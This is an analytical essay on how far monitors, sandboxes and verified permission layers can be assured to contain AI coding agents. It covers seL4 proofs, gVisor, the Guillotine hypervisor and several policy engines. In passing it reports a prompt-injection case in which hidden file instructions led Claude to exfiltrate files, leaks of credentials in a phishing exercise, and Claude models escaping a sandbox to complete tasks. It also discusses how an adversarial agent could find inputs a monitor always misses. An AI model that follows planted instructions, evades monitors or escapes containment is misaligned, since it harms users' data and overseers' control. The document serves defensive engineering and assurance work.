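A monitor that watches a coding agent, together with the code that enforces its verdict, resembles the car's action guard, though Bloomfield and Rushby don't apply these architectures to that case. Deciding whether a command is harmful is a kind of perception, because the monitor has to infer what is happening from a transcript. As in the car, the code applies a simple rule, but the rule depends on an inference that nobody can assure.

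On this reading, an agent with only a learned monitor is unassuredly guarded. If the monitor relies on the agent's own explanation of each command, this is architecture 3. Adding the sandbox and the proxy makes it architecture 4, and using several monitors built on different models brings it close to architecture 7. Bloomfield and Rushby's own advice for applications built on language models is consistent with this reading. They recommend an external guard with its own perception, but rate even that as only weakly assured.

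The comparison fails in one important respect. In the car, the emergency brake and the more sophisticated guard both deal with collisions. In the shop, the proxy backs up the monitor if the agent tries to send data to an unlisted host, but no conventional guard does so if the agent writes faulty refund code.

### Crude guards and weak layers

Even where a conventional guard exists, it may cover few hazards. The American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems help to some extent with rear-end collisions but do nothing about side-on crashes where roads cross. One US study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Automatic braking also does nothing to prevent some harms that aren't collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews.

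Crude guards also prevent some safe actions. If a car's emergency brake triggers too easily, the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set it off. If a proxy blocks a legitimate package registry, the shop's library stays out of date, and the developer may respond by permitting many more hosts.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two remedies. One is to change the job until a simple guard fits it, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. The other is to have several backup guards, each for a particular situation, and an assured detector that selects the right one. The shop could have a short list of hosts for library updates and an empty list for changes to the wording of its web pages. Ordinary code would have to choose between them based on something the agent can't alter, such as which button the developer pressed.

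A layer with weak assurance can also be worth having. Nuclear power stations typically have an operational control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a high standard. The safety case depends on the shutdown system. But emergency shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, and the limitation system makes them rarer. The limitation system doesn't need strong assurance, because the shutdown system is still there if it fails.

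A learned monitor can likewise reduce the number of forbidden requests that reach the proxy. If it stops 45 of the shop agent's 50 yearly attempts to reach a forbidden host, the proxy has to block only the other five. If the proxy fails on at most one such request in 10,000, the expected number of failures drops from at most 0.005 a year to at most 0.0005.

That calculation assumes that the proxy is as reliable on those five attempts as it was on all 50, which may well be false. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, in the hope that the programs would fail on different inputs. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if the failures had been independent. Some inputs are hard, and if one program fails on them, the others are more likely to fail too. Similarly, an attempt odd enough to get past the monitor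 may also be one that the proxy's programmer didn't think of. Nobody can safely multiply the two failure rates without a further argument, such as the formula that Littlewood and Rushby derived for pairs in which one component may have no faults.

### The case for measuring anyway

The argument so far is most convincing for failure rates like one in a billion, and a shop doesn't need a rate that low. Bloomfield and Rushby count one failure in a thousand as weak assurance and one in a million as modest, and they accept that valid statistical testing might be enough for AI systems that need only modest confidence.

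Monitors are also quick to test, since a developer can replay thousands of recorded sessions overnight. If a monitor catches every one of 3,000 harmful actions drawn at random from those it will face, its owners can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. The tests are still useful if the monitor fails some of them. If it misses about 17% of harmful actions, for example, 3,000 tests are enough to measure that rate to within a percentage point or two. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the number of tests needed becomes astronomical once there are failures among them, but this is a problem only for claims that failures are very rare.

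A measured miss rate of 17% is a bound supported by evidence. Many conventional programs have no bound as good, because nobody has analysed them thoroughly or measured how often they fail. It would be odd to treat an unexamined proxy as better assured than a carefully measured classifier. On this view, engineers can assure a learned monitor, but only weakly and only for conditions like those of the test.

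Those conditions are demanding even without an adversary. The test cases have to match real use, and someone has to label each one correctly, which is difficult if the harm is a subtle bug. The cases should also be independent, because 3,000 variations on ten basic attacks provide much less evidence than 3,000 different attacks. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if test results may depend on one another and there is little other evidence, a cautious assessor can become less confident as the number of successes grows, because the successes may come from a system that is not quite good enough.

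A learned monitor's measured failure rate is an average over the mix of inputs its testers used, but a harmful agent chooses its own inputs. A monitor that misses one in a thousand randomly drawn harmful actions will miss all of them if the agent finds a type the monitor always misses and uses only that type. There is good reason to expect such inputs, since researchers have repeatedly changed image classifiers' answers by altering images too slightly for people to notice.

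More testing doesn't necessarily reveal the remaining weak points. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety. One system has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. Both fail about once in a million demands, so they would look equally reliable in ordinary testing. After a billion demands, testers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. An agent that chooses its inputs could still look for the other 99,000 or so.

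Ordinary software can do better here because *p* doesn't depend on the mix of inputs. As Strigini and Povyakalo point out, a claim that software is free of faults still holds in any new setting with the same range of possible demands and the same required responses. If the proxy has no faults, the agent can't find one, however it chooses its requests.

The rest of the calculation is less reliable against an attacker. The tenfold factor came from past hours without failure, which are weak evidence about inputs that the agent has yet to try. If the attacker will find any fault that exists, the chance that the proxy holds is just *p*. Engineers who are 95% sure that the proxy has no faults should expect to be wrong one time in 20, and a long period without failures should barely reassure them.

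An agent attacking a learned monitor may have only a few attempts, may not find out why one failed, and may leave evidence in the log each time. The owners can therefore have skilled people or another AI model attack the monitor, and measure how often it fails. This is a much better test than random sampling, but the result applies only to attackers of about the same skill. In a set of template safety arguments for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend writing down all the reasons for doubting a claim, which they call defeaters, and dealing with each one. An obvious defeater for a learned monitor is that a future agent may be better at attacking it than the testers were. The owners can repeat the tests with each new model, but no amount of testing removes this doubt.

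The doubt about the proxy is whether *p* is anywhere near 95%. Ordinary software does not guarantee that, as the failure of Anthropic's custom proxy showed.

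## How far can a sandbox and its network limits be verified?

Engineers can justify a high value of *p*, the probability that a component has no dangerous fault, only if they have examined everything the component relies on, which for a sandbox can be a very large amount of code. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines, which implies thousands of bugs even if programmers have improved since the rule was coined. Most bugs are no use to an attacker, but one useful bug may be enough if a sandboxed program can reach it. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of this code the agent's programs can reach.

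### From system-call filters to virtual machines

When a program needs something outside its own memory, such as a file or a connection, it makes a system call to the kernel. The lightest sandboxes control what these calls can do. A system-call filter blocks some kinds of call, and a namespace restricts which of the computer's files, processes and network devices the program can see. Docker containers and Claude Code's sandbox on Linux both use these tools.

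The weakness is that the same Linux kernel enforces the restrictions and carries out the system calls they allow. The developers of the open-source alternative gVisor describe a program in such a sandbox as one system call away from compromising the host computer. Filters also need to be tailored to each program. If a program depends on one very general call, the filter has to allow it, which leaves a large part of the kernel exposed.

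Attackers still find flaws in Linux after decades of trying, and Heiser counts about ten critical exploits a year. *p* is therefore practically zero for the kernel as a whole, and a reviewer can only make the weaker claim that no flaw known on a given date is reachable through the filter.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and Linux. It runs as an ordinary program and has its own version of each Linux call it supports. If a sandboxed program asks for its process number, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table and the host kernel never hears of the request. gVisor itself may make only a short list of host calls. To get out, an attacker would have to break gVisor's kernel and then the host's, and the two share no code.

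That second kernel is still large. A personal blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, puts it at around 200,000 lines, which by Heiser's rule would contain 200 to 600 bugs. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents the memory errors behind many exploits, and they continuously feed it random inputs to find other bugs. *ClawLess* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts one published vulnerability in ten years for containers of gVisor's type, compared with 37 for Docker, five of which scored above 9 on a ten-point severity scale. These counts depend partly on how hard people have looked for vulnerabilities in each system.

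ClawLess verifies an agent's access rules but not the sandbox that enforces them. It uses an automated solver to check the rules for contradictions and then enforces them with gVisor. Lu and colleagues have to assume that gVisor and the hardware are free of vulnerabilities, and they acknowledge that no such software or hardware exists.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which need not be trusted for a claim about the host computer to hold. The claim still depends on the hypervisor, the code that simulates disks and network cards, and any part of the host kernel that they use. The amount of trusted code varies too much with the devices provided for a single line count to mean much. gVisor's *Security Model* points out that simulating a device can be more complicated than handling a system call, and that the supporting program often runs without a sandbox.

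gVisor's developers have an interest in that comparison, but Anthropic also gives the two approaches the same rating, "excellent", on condition that someone sets them up correctly. The evidence for either is mostly a record of surviving attack. That is worth something, though it is much less than the billion-hour claims of aviation, and it says little about attackers more skilled than those so far.

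### What the seL4 proof covers

A separation kernel isolates programs from one another and does as little else as possible. The best-studied example is seL4, a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines that can be configured for this purpose. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, so a fault in one of them can't spread unless the configuration allows it.

In 2009, seL4's developers finished a proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the details. The specification describes mathematically what each system call may do. The proof establishes that

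behaviours of the code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

Anything true of every allowed behaviour is then true of the code, so the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and no malformed request can subvert it. People wrote the proof, and the program Isabelle/HOL checked every step.

The hardest work was finding and proving invariants, facts that hold before and after every system call. For example, each reference inside the kernel points to an object of the expected type. The team proved more than 150 invariants, and this work took 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages.

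A kernel that matches its specification could still be insecure if the specification is flawed. The team therefore proved that the specification enforces integrity, meaning that a program can't change data without permission, and later that it enforces confidentiality. They also used automated tools to show that the compiled program matches the C code, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted.

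Proving confidentiality took about five times as much effort as proving integrity, because secrecy doesn't automatically carry over from a specification to code. Suppose the specification lets a variable that one program can see become either 0 or 1. Code that sets it to 0 when another program's secret bit is 1, and to 1 otherwise, obeys the specification but reveals the secret. Klein and colleagues had to remove every such visible free choice from the specification and change how the kernel decides which program runs next, since that decision could also leak information.

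Proving the kernel correct took about 20 person-years, including nine on reusable tools, compared with about two to design and write it. Trustworthy Systems, the group that did the work, counted 200,000 lines of proof, or about 3,500 printed pages, for 7,500 lines of verified C. Heiser now puts the collection of proofs at well over a million lines.

The kernel and its proof together cost $362 per line of code, and Klein and colleagues expected a similar new kernel to cost $127. They compared this with an industry estimate of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme for secure products. Even the highest level doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code.

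Certification and small size are weaker evidence than this kind of proof. According to *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), engineers used a theorem prover to verify INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial separation kernel, only "to some extent". Heiser notes that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in several commercial systems built on small kernels, including QNX and INTEGRITY.

Verification of seL4's C code uncovered 144 defects, in addition to 16 that student projects and early work on another version had found before verification began in earnest. Since 2009, the seL4 project has recorded no functional defect in verified code, but it has found defects in unverified versions and in the unverified parts of verified ones, such as the code that starts the kernel. This contrast suggests that careful programming alone doesn't explain the lack of recorded defects in verified code, although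 the project is reporting on itself and the unverified parts may be harder to get right.

The proofs depend on several assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those about hardware, devices and timing in plain language, and Klein and colleagues state the one about configuration, which applies to the proofs of integrity and confidentiality:

- **Hardware.** The processor works as documented. About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors), the management of the processor's caches and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are also correct.
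- **Devices.** No network card or other device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. Modern computers have hardware to restrict such devices, but according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions covers it.
- **Configuration.** The permissions handed out at the start match the policy. If someone gives the agent's program access to the credential store's memory, the kernel will faithfully allow it.
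- **Timing.** The confidentiality proof has no concept of time, so it doesn't exclude timing channels, in which a program learns a secret from how long things take.

Timing channels are also a problem for gVisor and ordinary virtual machines, and software can't always close them. Sison (2026) recounts tests in which Intel-type and Arm processors had no instruction to clear some of the internal state that one program leaves behind for the next. The online shop's simplest precaution is to keep its keys on a different machine from the agent.

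The verified versions also differ from what a company would want for its agents. Heiser reports that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. A coding agent needs Linux tools, which on seL4 means running Linux in a virtual machine. Support for Intel's virtualisation hardware is one of the unverified parts in which the project has found defects. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* reports, though, that the confidentiality proof now extends to 64-bit Arm processors.

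Proving Linux correct would take far more effort than proving seL4 correct. Heiser reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If Linux's specification were 1,000 times as long as seL4's, its proof would take 11 million person-years, compared with 11 for seL4. Dividing the specification into *k* independent modules would reduce that by a factor of *k* at best. AI may reduce the effort too. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines language models with a proof assistant and tests the combination on seL4's theorems. If proofs took less effort, more code could be verified, but the proofs would still depend on assumptions about hardware, and someone would still have to choose the right permissions.

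seL4 is already useful for network limits in one respect. Heiser describes a layout in which untrusted programs have a channel to one trusted component, such as a firewall, and no other channels. If the configuration is right and the assumptions hold, the kernel's proof then rules out any other route through the software. This gives the filter complete mediation, which is usually the hardest part to establish. The filter itself would still need verifying. But most components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines, and early trials suggest that automated tools can verify components of that size.

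### A design for hostile models

Physical separation goes further by running the agent on hardware that no sensitive system shares. An inspector can confirm, without reading any code, that no cable or radio link connects two machines. But an agent cut off completely is of little use, so most designs need some connection, and the software that handles it is again part of the trusted base.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor for models that may be trying to escape. It would confine the computer that runs the model, whereas the shop's sandbox confines only the commands that a model running elsewhere requests. The paper describes a design, not a working system.

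In Guillotine, the model and the hypervisor run on separate processor cores. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory, which eliminates many timing channels because the two sides don't share the caches that cause them. The hypervisor can pause the model, inspect its memory, cut its power or prevent it from creating new executable code.

The model can't directly access a disk, network or graphics processor. It writes its requests into a small shared area of memory, and the hypervisor checks each one and carries out those that are acceptable. The hypervisor can be simpler than usual because it doesn't have to share its processors with guests. Mickens and colleagues recommend formally verifying it, as was done for seL4.

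Guillotine has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under the basic restrictions. The second restricts its connections further, and the third blocks them all. The fourth switches off the power and disconnects the cables, the fifth damages the cables so that someone has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the machinery, such as by flooding it. Seven administrators share control. Three can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it takes five, so a model that has manipulated one or two of them gains little. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically.

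Conventional engineering could verify much of this, including the missing wires, the voting rule and the automatic disconnection. But Mickens and colleagues rely on a detector to identify misbehavior, and they treat it as a black box. The detector is inside the trusted base, and several of their suggestions for it involve interpreting the model's internal activity or its outputs. Administrators can act without the detector if they notice the problem themselves. Guillotine would therefore provide well-assured ways to stop a model, but the decision to use them could still depend on a learned monitor.

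### Three products at Anthropic

The account that Anthropic published in May 2026 shows how some of these mechanisms performed in practice. Its three products use different boundaries:

| Product | Boundary | What the agent's code can reach | Trusted base includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, when it runs code | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files for one session, and nothing on the user's computer | gVisor, the host system and Anthropic's internal network settings |
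| Claude Code | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Files to read, the project folder to write to, and no network by default | The computer's own kernel and the process that applies the sandbox |
| Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user selects, with a choice of read-only, read-write or no-delete access | Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, and the tools that run outside the machine |

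The agent in claude.ai can do the least damage because it has the least access. Claude Code's sandbox is quick and uses few resources, but it depends on the user's own kernel and, when a command needs an exception, on the user's judgement. Cowork has a stronger boundary but takes longer to start. Two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would keep working even if the agent took full control inside the machine, so a reviewer should give those two the most weight.

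Stronger containment can weaken monitoring. For example, the boundary around Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies use to watch their computers. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation layers held while its own allowlist proxy failed. This is useful evidence, since few companies have described their failures in such detail. But the report covers only the failures that somebody noticed, and attackers had little reason to break a hypervisor while there were easier ways to get data out. Anthropic also mentions that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, but doesn't specify what kind of sandbox.

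The proxy failure involved Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. A file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions, which Claude followed, uploading other files from the folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on its list.

Anthropic counts this as a failure of the proxy, but also says the sandbox worked perfectly. The code did what its rule required, but the rule was too broad, so even a proof as thorough as seL4's would not have stopped the files from leaving. The incident came from a mistake in the requirements, like those behind modern aircraft accidents, and provides almost no evidence about *p*.

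The proxy checks only whether a host is on the list of permitted hosts. The agent can then use everything that any host on the list will do for someone who contacts it, which is why Anthropic now treats each entry as permission to use all of that host's functions. A reviewer can read the list in a minute, but working out everything a single host will do may take days, and the host's owner can change what it does at any time.

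Anthropic fixed this by making *F*(*h*) smaller. A new proxy inspects requests to Anthropic's servers and accepts only those that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so uploads to other accounts fail. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork requests from others. The fix closes the known route, but the proxy is another piece of custom software, and an agent in full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with it.

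In the internal phishing exercise, Claude leaked credentials in 24 of 25 runs, also through a permitted path. Claude Code's sandbox lets programs read files by default, so a user who keeps keys on the same computer relies heavily on the network limit to protect them, unless the settings also block access to the folder that holds them.

### What a reviewer can check

Several people have published scales for grading sandboxes. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, usefully distinguishes a control that a program can simply ignore from one that the kernel enforces, and both from a design in which the protected thing isn't there at all. The taxonomy is still awaiting community review, and its scores describe products. A reviewer has to examine one installation, where a single setting can matter more than the choice of product. The following checks are all possible without any knowledge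 of the model:

1. **Configuration.** Confirm that the agent's commands really run inside the sandbox, by having the agent attempt a harmless write and a harmless connection that the rules forbid. List everything that runs outside, such as local tool servers and scripts that start automatically. Make sure the agent can't edit its own settings. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats this as mandatory, and says the tool shouldn't even let a user approve such an edit. Check for optional modes that weaken the boundary: gVisor (2020) warns that using the host's networking code allows 15 additional system calls.

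2. **Reachable services.** List every host the sandbox can contact, including other services on the same computer or local network. For each, write down what it can do for a caller, whether it accepts uploads and whether it can contact further hosts on the caller's behalf. Include the servers that translate host names into addresses, since NVIDIA warns that these lookups can carry data out too. Find out who can add to the list.

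3. **Credentials inside.** Search the sandbox's files, shared folders and environment variables (settings that programs inherit when they start) for passwords, keys and tokens. For each one found, record what it permits and when it expires. georgebuilds considers the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and unprotected credentials, to be a false sense of security. If the search is thorough and finds nothing, the result holds for any model, because an agent can't leak a key that it can't reach.

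4. **Patch state.** Record the exact versions of the kernel, the hypervisor, the sandbox and the proxy, and compare them with published vulnerabilities. For seL4, check that the installed version is on the list of verified configurations. This check goes out of date even if nobody touches the installation: at ten critical Linux exploits a year, a new one appears about every five weeks.

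## What can a permission layer be proved to enforce?

A sandbox puts the same limits on every command, whatever the developer asked for. The permission layer checks each request separately, so its rules can be more specific to the task. Its designers generally aim for least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions it needs.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this is harder for agents than for ordinary programs. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can choose its permissions from a fixed set before anyone installs it. The shop agent gets its task as a sentence, and the task may change a few messages later. It needs the package registry to update a library, but not to correct product descriptions.

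### Capabilities and rules

Operating systems represent permissions in two main ways. An access control list belongs to a resource and names everyone who may use it. A capability, the form seL4 uses, is a token that lets its holder perform specific operations on a particular resource. A program can't use a resource without the right token, so a reviewer can work out what the program can do from the tokens it holds.

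Anthropic does something similar in the web version of Claude Code when the agent uses Git, the version-control program. The sandbox contains a credential that works only with a proxy outside it. The proxy checks the credential and the request, for instance by confirming that the agent is pushing to the branch chosen for the session. It attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub only after these checks pass. Under this setup, the shop agent could push to its own branch but would have no credential that let it push to the live one.

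Other permissions depend on what has happened so far, and for those the shop needs a policy engine, a program that compares each request with written rules. A deterministic engine always gives the same answer to the same request in the same state. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, describe an engine of this kind whose rules are short enough to read. Adapted to the shop, one of them would look like this:

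```
rule tests-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "src/**"
```

If the agent, or any program it starts, tries to commit code (record a new version of it), the engine kills the command unless the tests have passed since the last change to the source folder. The engine has to remember only two times, and it allows the commit if

time of last successful test run > time of last change to the source

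ActPlane enforces such rules inside the Linux kernel, so they also apply to a commit made by a script. Its "kill" rules act just after a forbidden operation begins, while its "block" rules stop it before it begins, so the shop would want "block" rules for anything it can't undo.

Anyone can read this rule and predict how it will treat a given commit, but its readability is no evidence that the engine's code follows it for every request an agent might make.

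### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney try to supply that evidence with a method called containment verification. It proves a property of the program that receives the AI model's requests, and it assumes almost nothing about the model itself. The proof represents the model as a procedure with no body and specifies only the type of its result, such as "read a file" followed by a path. The proof must then hold for every possible value of that type, which verification specialists call havoc.

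A proof about a permission layer covers every action an AI model could choose, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, provided that they can act only through that layer.

To state the theorem, suppose the program is in state *s* and receives action *a*. It produces an event *e* and moves to state *s*′. The event is either an effect on the outside world or, if the program refuses the action, no effect. The policy is a statement π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) that is true if the step is acceptable. Engineers also write a specification, a simpler abstract version of the program with its own states *S*, events *E* and policy Π. The program refines the specification if it meets three conditions:

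1. The two starting states correspond.
2. Whenever *s* corresponds to *S* and the program can take the step (*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), the specification can take a step (*S*, *a*, *E*, *S*′) on the same action, where *E* corresponds to *e* and *S*′ to *s*′.
3. Whenever that step of the specification satisfies Π, the program's step satisfies π.

The theorem has two premises. The program must refine the specification, and every step of every possible run of the specification must satisfy Π, whatever actions arrive. Then, for any sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, …,

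π(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) is true for every *i*

The proof matches each run of the program to a run of the specification. The first condition gives a matching start, and repeated use of the second builds the rest of the specification's run from the same actions. Every step of that run satisfies Π by assumption, so by the third condition every step of the program's run satisfies π. The theorem holds for all sequences of actions, so it holds however an AI model chooses its actions.

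The trusted base doesn't include the AI model, its prompt or its training. It does include:

- the policy π, because the theorem shows only that the program obeys it;
- the definitions of which states and events correspond;
- Dafny, the programming language whose verifier checks the proof, and the compiler that turns the verified Dafny code into Python;
- the parser that turns the AI model's text into a typed action, and a small piece of code that passes the action on;
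- effect exclusivity, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through this interface, and that every such effect appears in the proof as an event.

Effect exclusivity has to be established by inspecting each installation, and it often fails. Anthropic lists Claude Code's built-in file tools, its hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments) and the servers that supply extra tools as running outside the sandbox, so a theorem about shell commands alone would not cover them. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine puts them within one boundary, but a theorem about typed actions would still need each of them to pass through the interface.

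### Reads, tools and steps in PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the method to the four actions of PocketFlow, which has only about 100 lines of code, with a policy of three rules. Suppose the shop used it with `/shop` as the workspace, two permitted tools called `run_tests` and `fetch_package`, and a limit of 200 steps. The program's state would include a list of files read, a list of tools called and a step count *n*. The rules require that

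- every path in the list of reads starts with `/shop`;
- every tool in the list of calls is `run_tests` or `fetch_package`;
- *n* ≤ 200.

At the start both lists are empty and *n* is 0, so all three rules hold. The proof then covers each kind of action. If the AI model's action is a request for `/shop/cart.js`, the program reads the file and adds the path to the list, and the first rule still holds. If the request is for `/home/dev/keys`, the program produces a no-effect event and leaves the list unchanged. Tool calls work the same way, and the program takes no further steps after the 200th. Since the rules hold at the start and no action can break them, they hold after any number of actions.

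The first rule compares only the beginning of a path, so `/shop/../home/dev/keys` matches `/shop` even though the two dots lead back out of that folder. The program has to convert paths to a standard form before comparing them. If it doesn't, the rule fails to protect the keys, even though the theorem is still true.

The second rule establishes that the agent calls only permitted tools, but not what those tools do. `run_tests` runs code that the agent may have just written, and that code can open files and connections without producing any event in the proof. Effect exclusivity then fails, which is why Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox underneath. For the shop agent, the theorem would be useful mainly for tools with fixed behaviour, such as one that fetches a named package.

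The proof also does not fully cover the running program, because it concerns a mathematical description that leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events, but such tests cover only the cases tried.

### A safety rule about an empty list

Specifications and proofs of this kind used to take experts months or years. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write them in a seven-stage pipeline. They ran it four times in total, on two small agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's program, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens.

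A language model can safely write a proof because Dafny rejects any mistake in it, but letting the model write the specification is riskier because Dafny can't check whether the specification is the right one. The obvious danger is a specification that merely restates the code and is therefore bound to be true. To prevent this, the pipeline normally hides the code from the step that writes the safety property. This step sees only the interface and a template of standard properties. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the pipeline without hiding the code.

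Each specification also had to pass three checks before the final proof:

1. Dafny can parse it and finds no type errors within 30 seconds.
2. Verification fails if someone strips the proof down to almost nothing. If it still succeeded, the specification would be demanding too little.
3. Verification fails if a language model inserts a plausible error into the proof file.

All the specifications passed, including one with a safety rule that had no effect. The document agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had fields for files read and tools called and none for documents. With the barrier in place, the language model recorded each document as a tool call. This label was wrong, but the proof did show that every document was on the approved list.

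Without the barrier, the language model could see that documents weren't tools, so it left the list of tool calls alone. The safety rule was

for every *t* in *calls*, *t* is in *allowed*

and *calls* was always empty. A statement about every member of an empty list is true whatever it claims about them. Logicians call this vacuous truth. The proof was valid, but it placed no restriction on which documents the agent could read. The second and third checks missed the problem because they tested other parts of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose a further check that each list can have something in it in at least one reachable state.

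The language model with more information wrote the worse specification, and Dafny's output did not distinguish it from the good one. A reviewer who is told that an agent is "formally verified" should therefore ask for the rule in plain words and one example of an action the rule blocks.

### What three other systems establish

Tether, the monitor from Sistla and colleagues that tracks sensitive data from file to file, addresses the `run_tests` problem. It describes what each command does as a series of abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". In simplified form, its upload rule allows an upload only if the file is labeled "public".

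Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, another language with a proof checker, and proved some facts about every policy in it. For example, nobody can cancel a denial by adding a more permissive rule, and a refused action leaves all the labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local network. Each proof has the form

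for every starting state and every sequence of permitted actions, the result is not a bad state

The sequences can be of any length. A language model helped to write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they depend on a component called Isolate that infers those actions from system calls. If Isolate misses a copy, the label doesn't follow the data, and the policy applies its rules correctly to an incorrect history. Sistla and colleagues tested Isolate instead of proving it correct. They generated random chains of file operations, worked out the right labels directly, and then ran the same chains with randomly chosen commands to see whether Isolate led to the same labels and decisions. They also had an AI agent attack the system. These tests exposed several bugs, and the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. The zero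 rate applies only to that attacker and those ten tasks.

Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode on 344 harmful runs. Tether blocked all of them, and the classifier blocked 91.6%. When given Tether's rules in writing, the classifier raised fewer false alarms but blocked only 89.2%. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs whose actions Tether can model, and because the researchers refined the policy partly by running it on benchmark cases. Of the runs they excluded, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content that no formal monitor could make.

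Zheng and colleagues claim that, in ActPlane, the kernel checks every event that reaches one of its hooks, and that an agent may add rules but can't weaken those loaded before it started. They support both claims with a description of the design and with experiments, but not with a machine-checked proof. The experiments do show the value of enforcement in the kernel. When a forbidden action was hidden behind a harmless-looking command, three systems that checked only the agent's tool calls caught almost none of the violations.

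In ClawLess, from Lu and colleagues, the solver checks a configuration against general policies. One policy is that a sandboxed script never has more permissions than the agent that launched it:

permissions of script ⊆ permissions of agent ⊆ permissions of monitor

One ClawLess policy gives the agent only the "visible" permission for a credential file, so the agent can refer to the file without reading it. Another requires the agent to have "no execute", a restriction that ClawLess counts as a permission, for every file on the system. Taken literally, these policies conflict, because "visible" can't be the agent's only permission for the credential if it must also have "no execute". A solver immediately finds such slips, which people easily overlook. But Lu and colleagues report no tests of the running system.

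| System | What a machine has checked | What supports the rest |
|---|---|---|
| PocketFlow (Moon and Varshney) | The program obeys the policy for every sequence of typed actions | Tests of the compiled code, and the assumption of effect exclusivity |
| Tether (Sistla and colleagues) | The policy has seven stated properties for every sequence of abstract actions | Random tests and simulated attacks on the step that infers the actions |
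| ActPlane (Zheng and colleagues) | No proof of enforcement | The design, and experiments with 190 recorded sessions |
| ClawLess (Lu and colleagues) | A configuration satisfies the general policies | The assumption that gVisor and the hardware have no flaws |

None of the four has a proof that covers every step from the written rule to the effect on the computer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found the same gap in a survey of 21 designs that let individual users set an agent's permissions. Eleven had some kind of formal specification and twelve had deterministic enforcement, but none had a proof that the enforcement was correct. Two had a formal analysis of the design, but not of the code.

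Michael and Roesner argue that such proofs would be worth the effort because the code that enforces permissions is a small part of any agent. The PocketFlow result supports their argument, at least for very small programs. Moon and Varshney think the real test is larger frameworks with dozens of kinds of action.

### From what a user means to what a rule requires

Even a complete proof would take the written rule as given. To study how far written instructions are from enforceable rules, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in 64 popular projects. They found 1,361 instructions about what an agent should or shouldn't do. For 1,127 of them, software could observe whether the agent had complied. Only 26.4% of these were complete as written, such as a ban on pushing directly to the main branch. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project.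 For example, a policy engine can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until someone identifies the command that does that. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task, such as whether the user had approved a particular change.

An AI agent can fill in the missing details. Zheng and colleagues had one translate 607 instructions into ActPlane rules for about three cents each, and every rule compiled. They then tested 38 instructions on recorded sessions. ActPlane enforces its rules deterministically, but it detected only 77.2% of the violations, and many of the misses came from rules that were too narrow. Rules that were too broad caused 17 of its 18 false alarms. After the agent saw the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%. Detection might be lower on new cases, because this test reused the cases that had exposed the mistakes.

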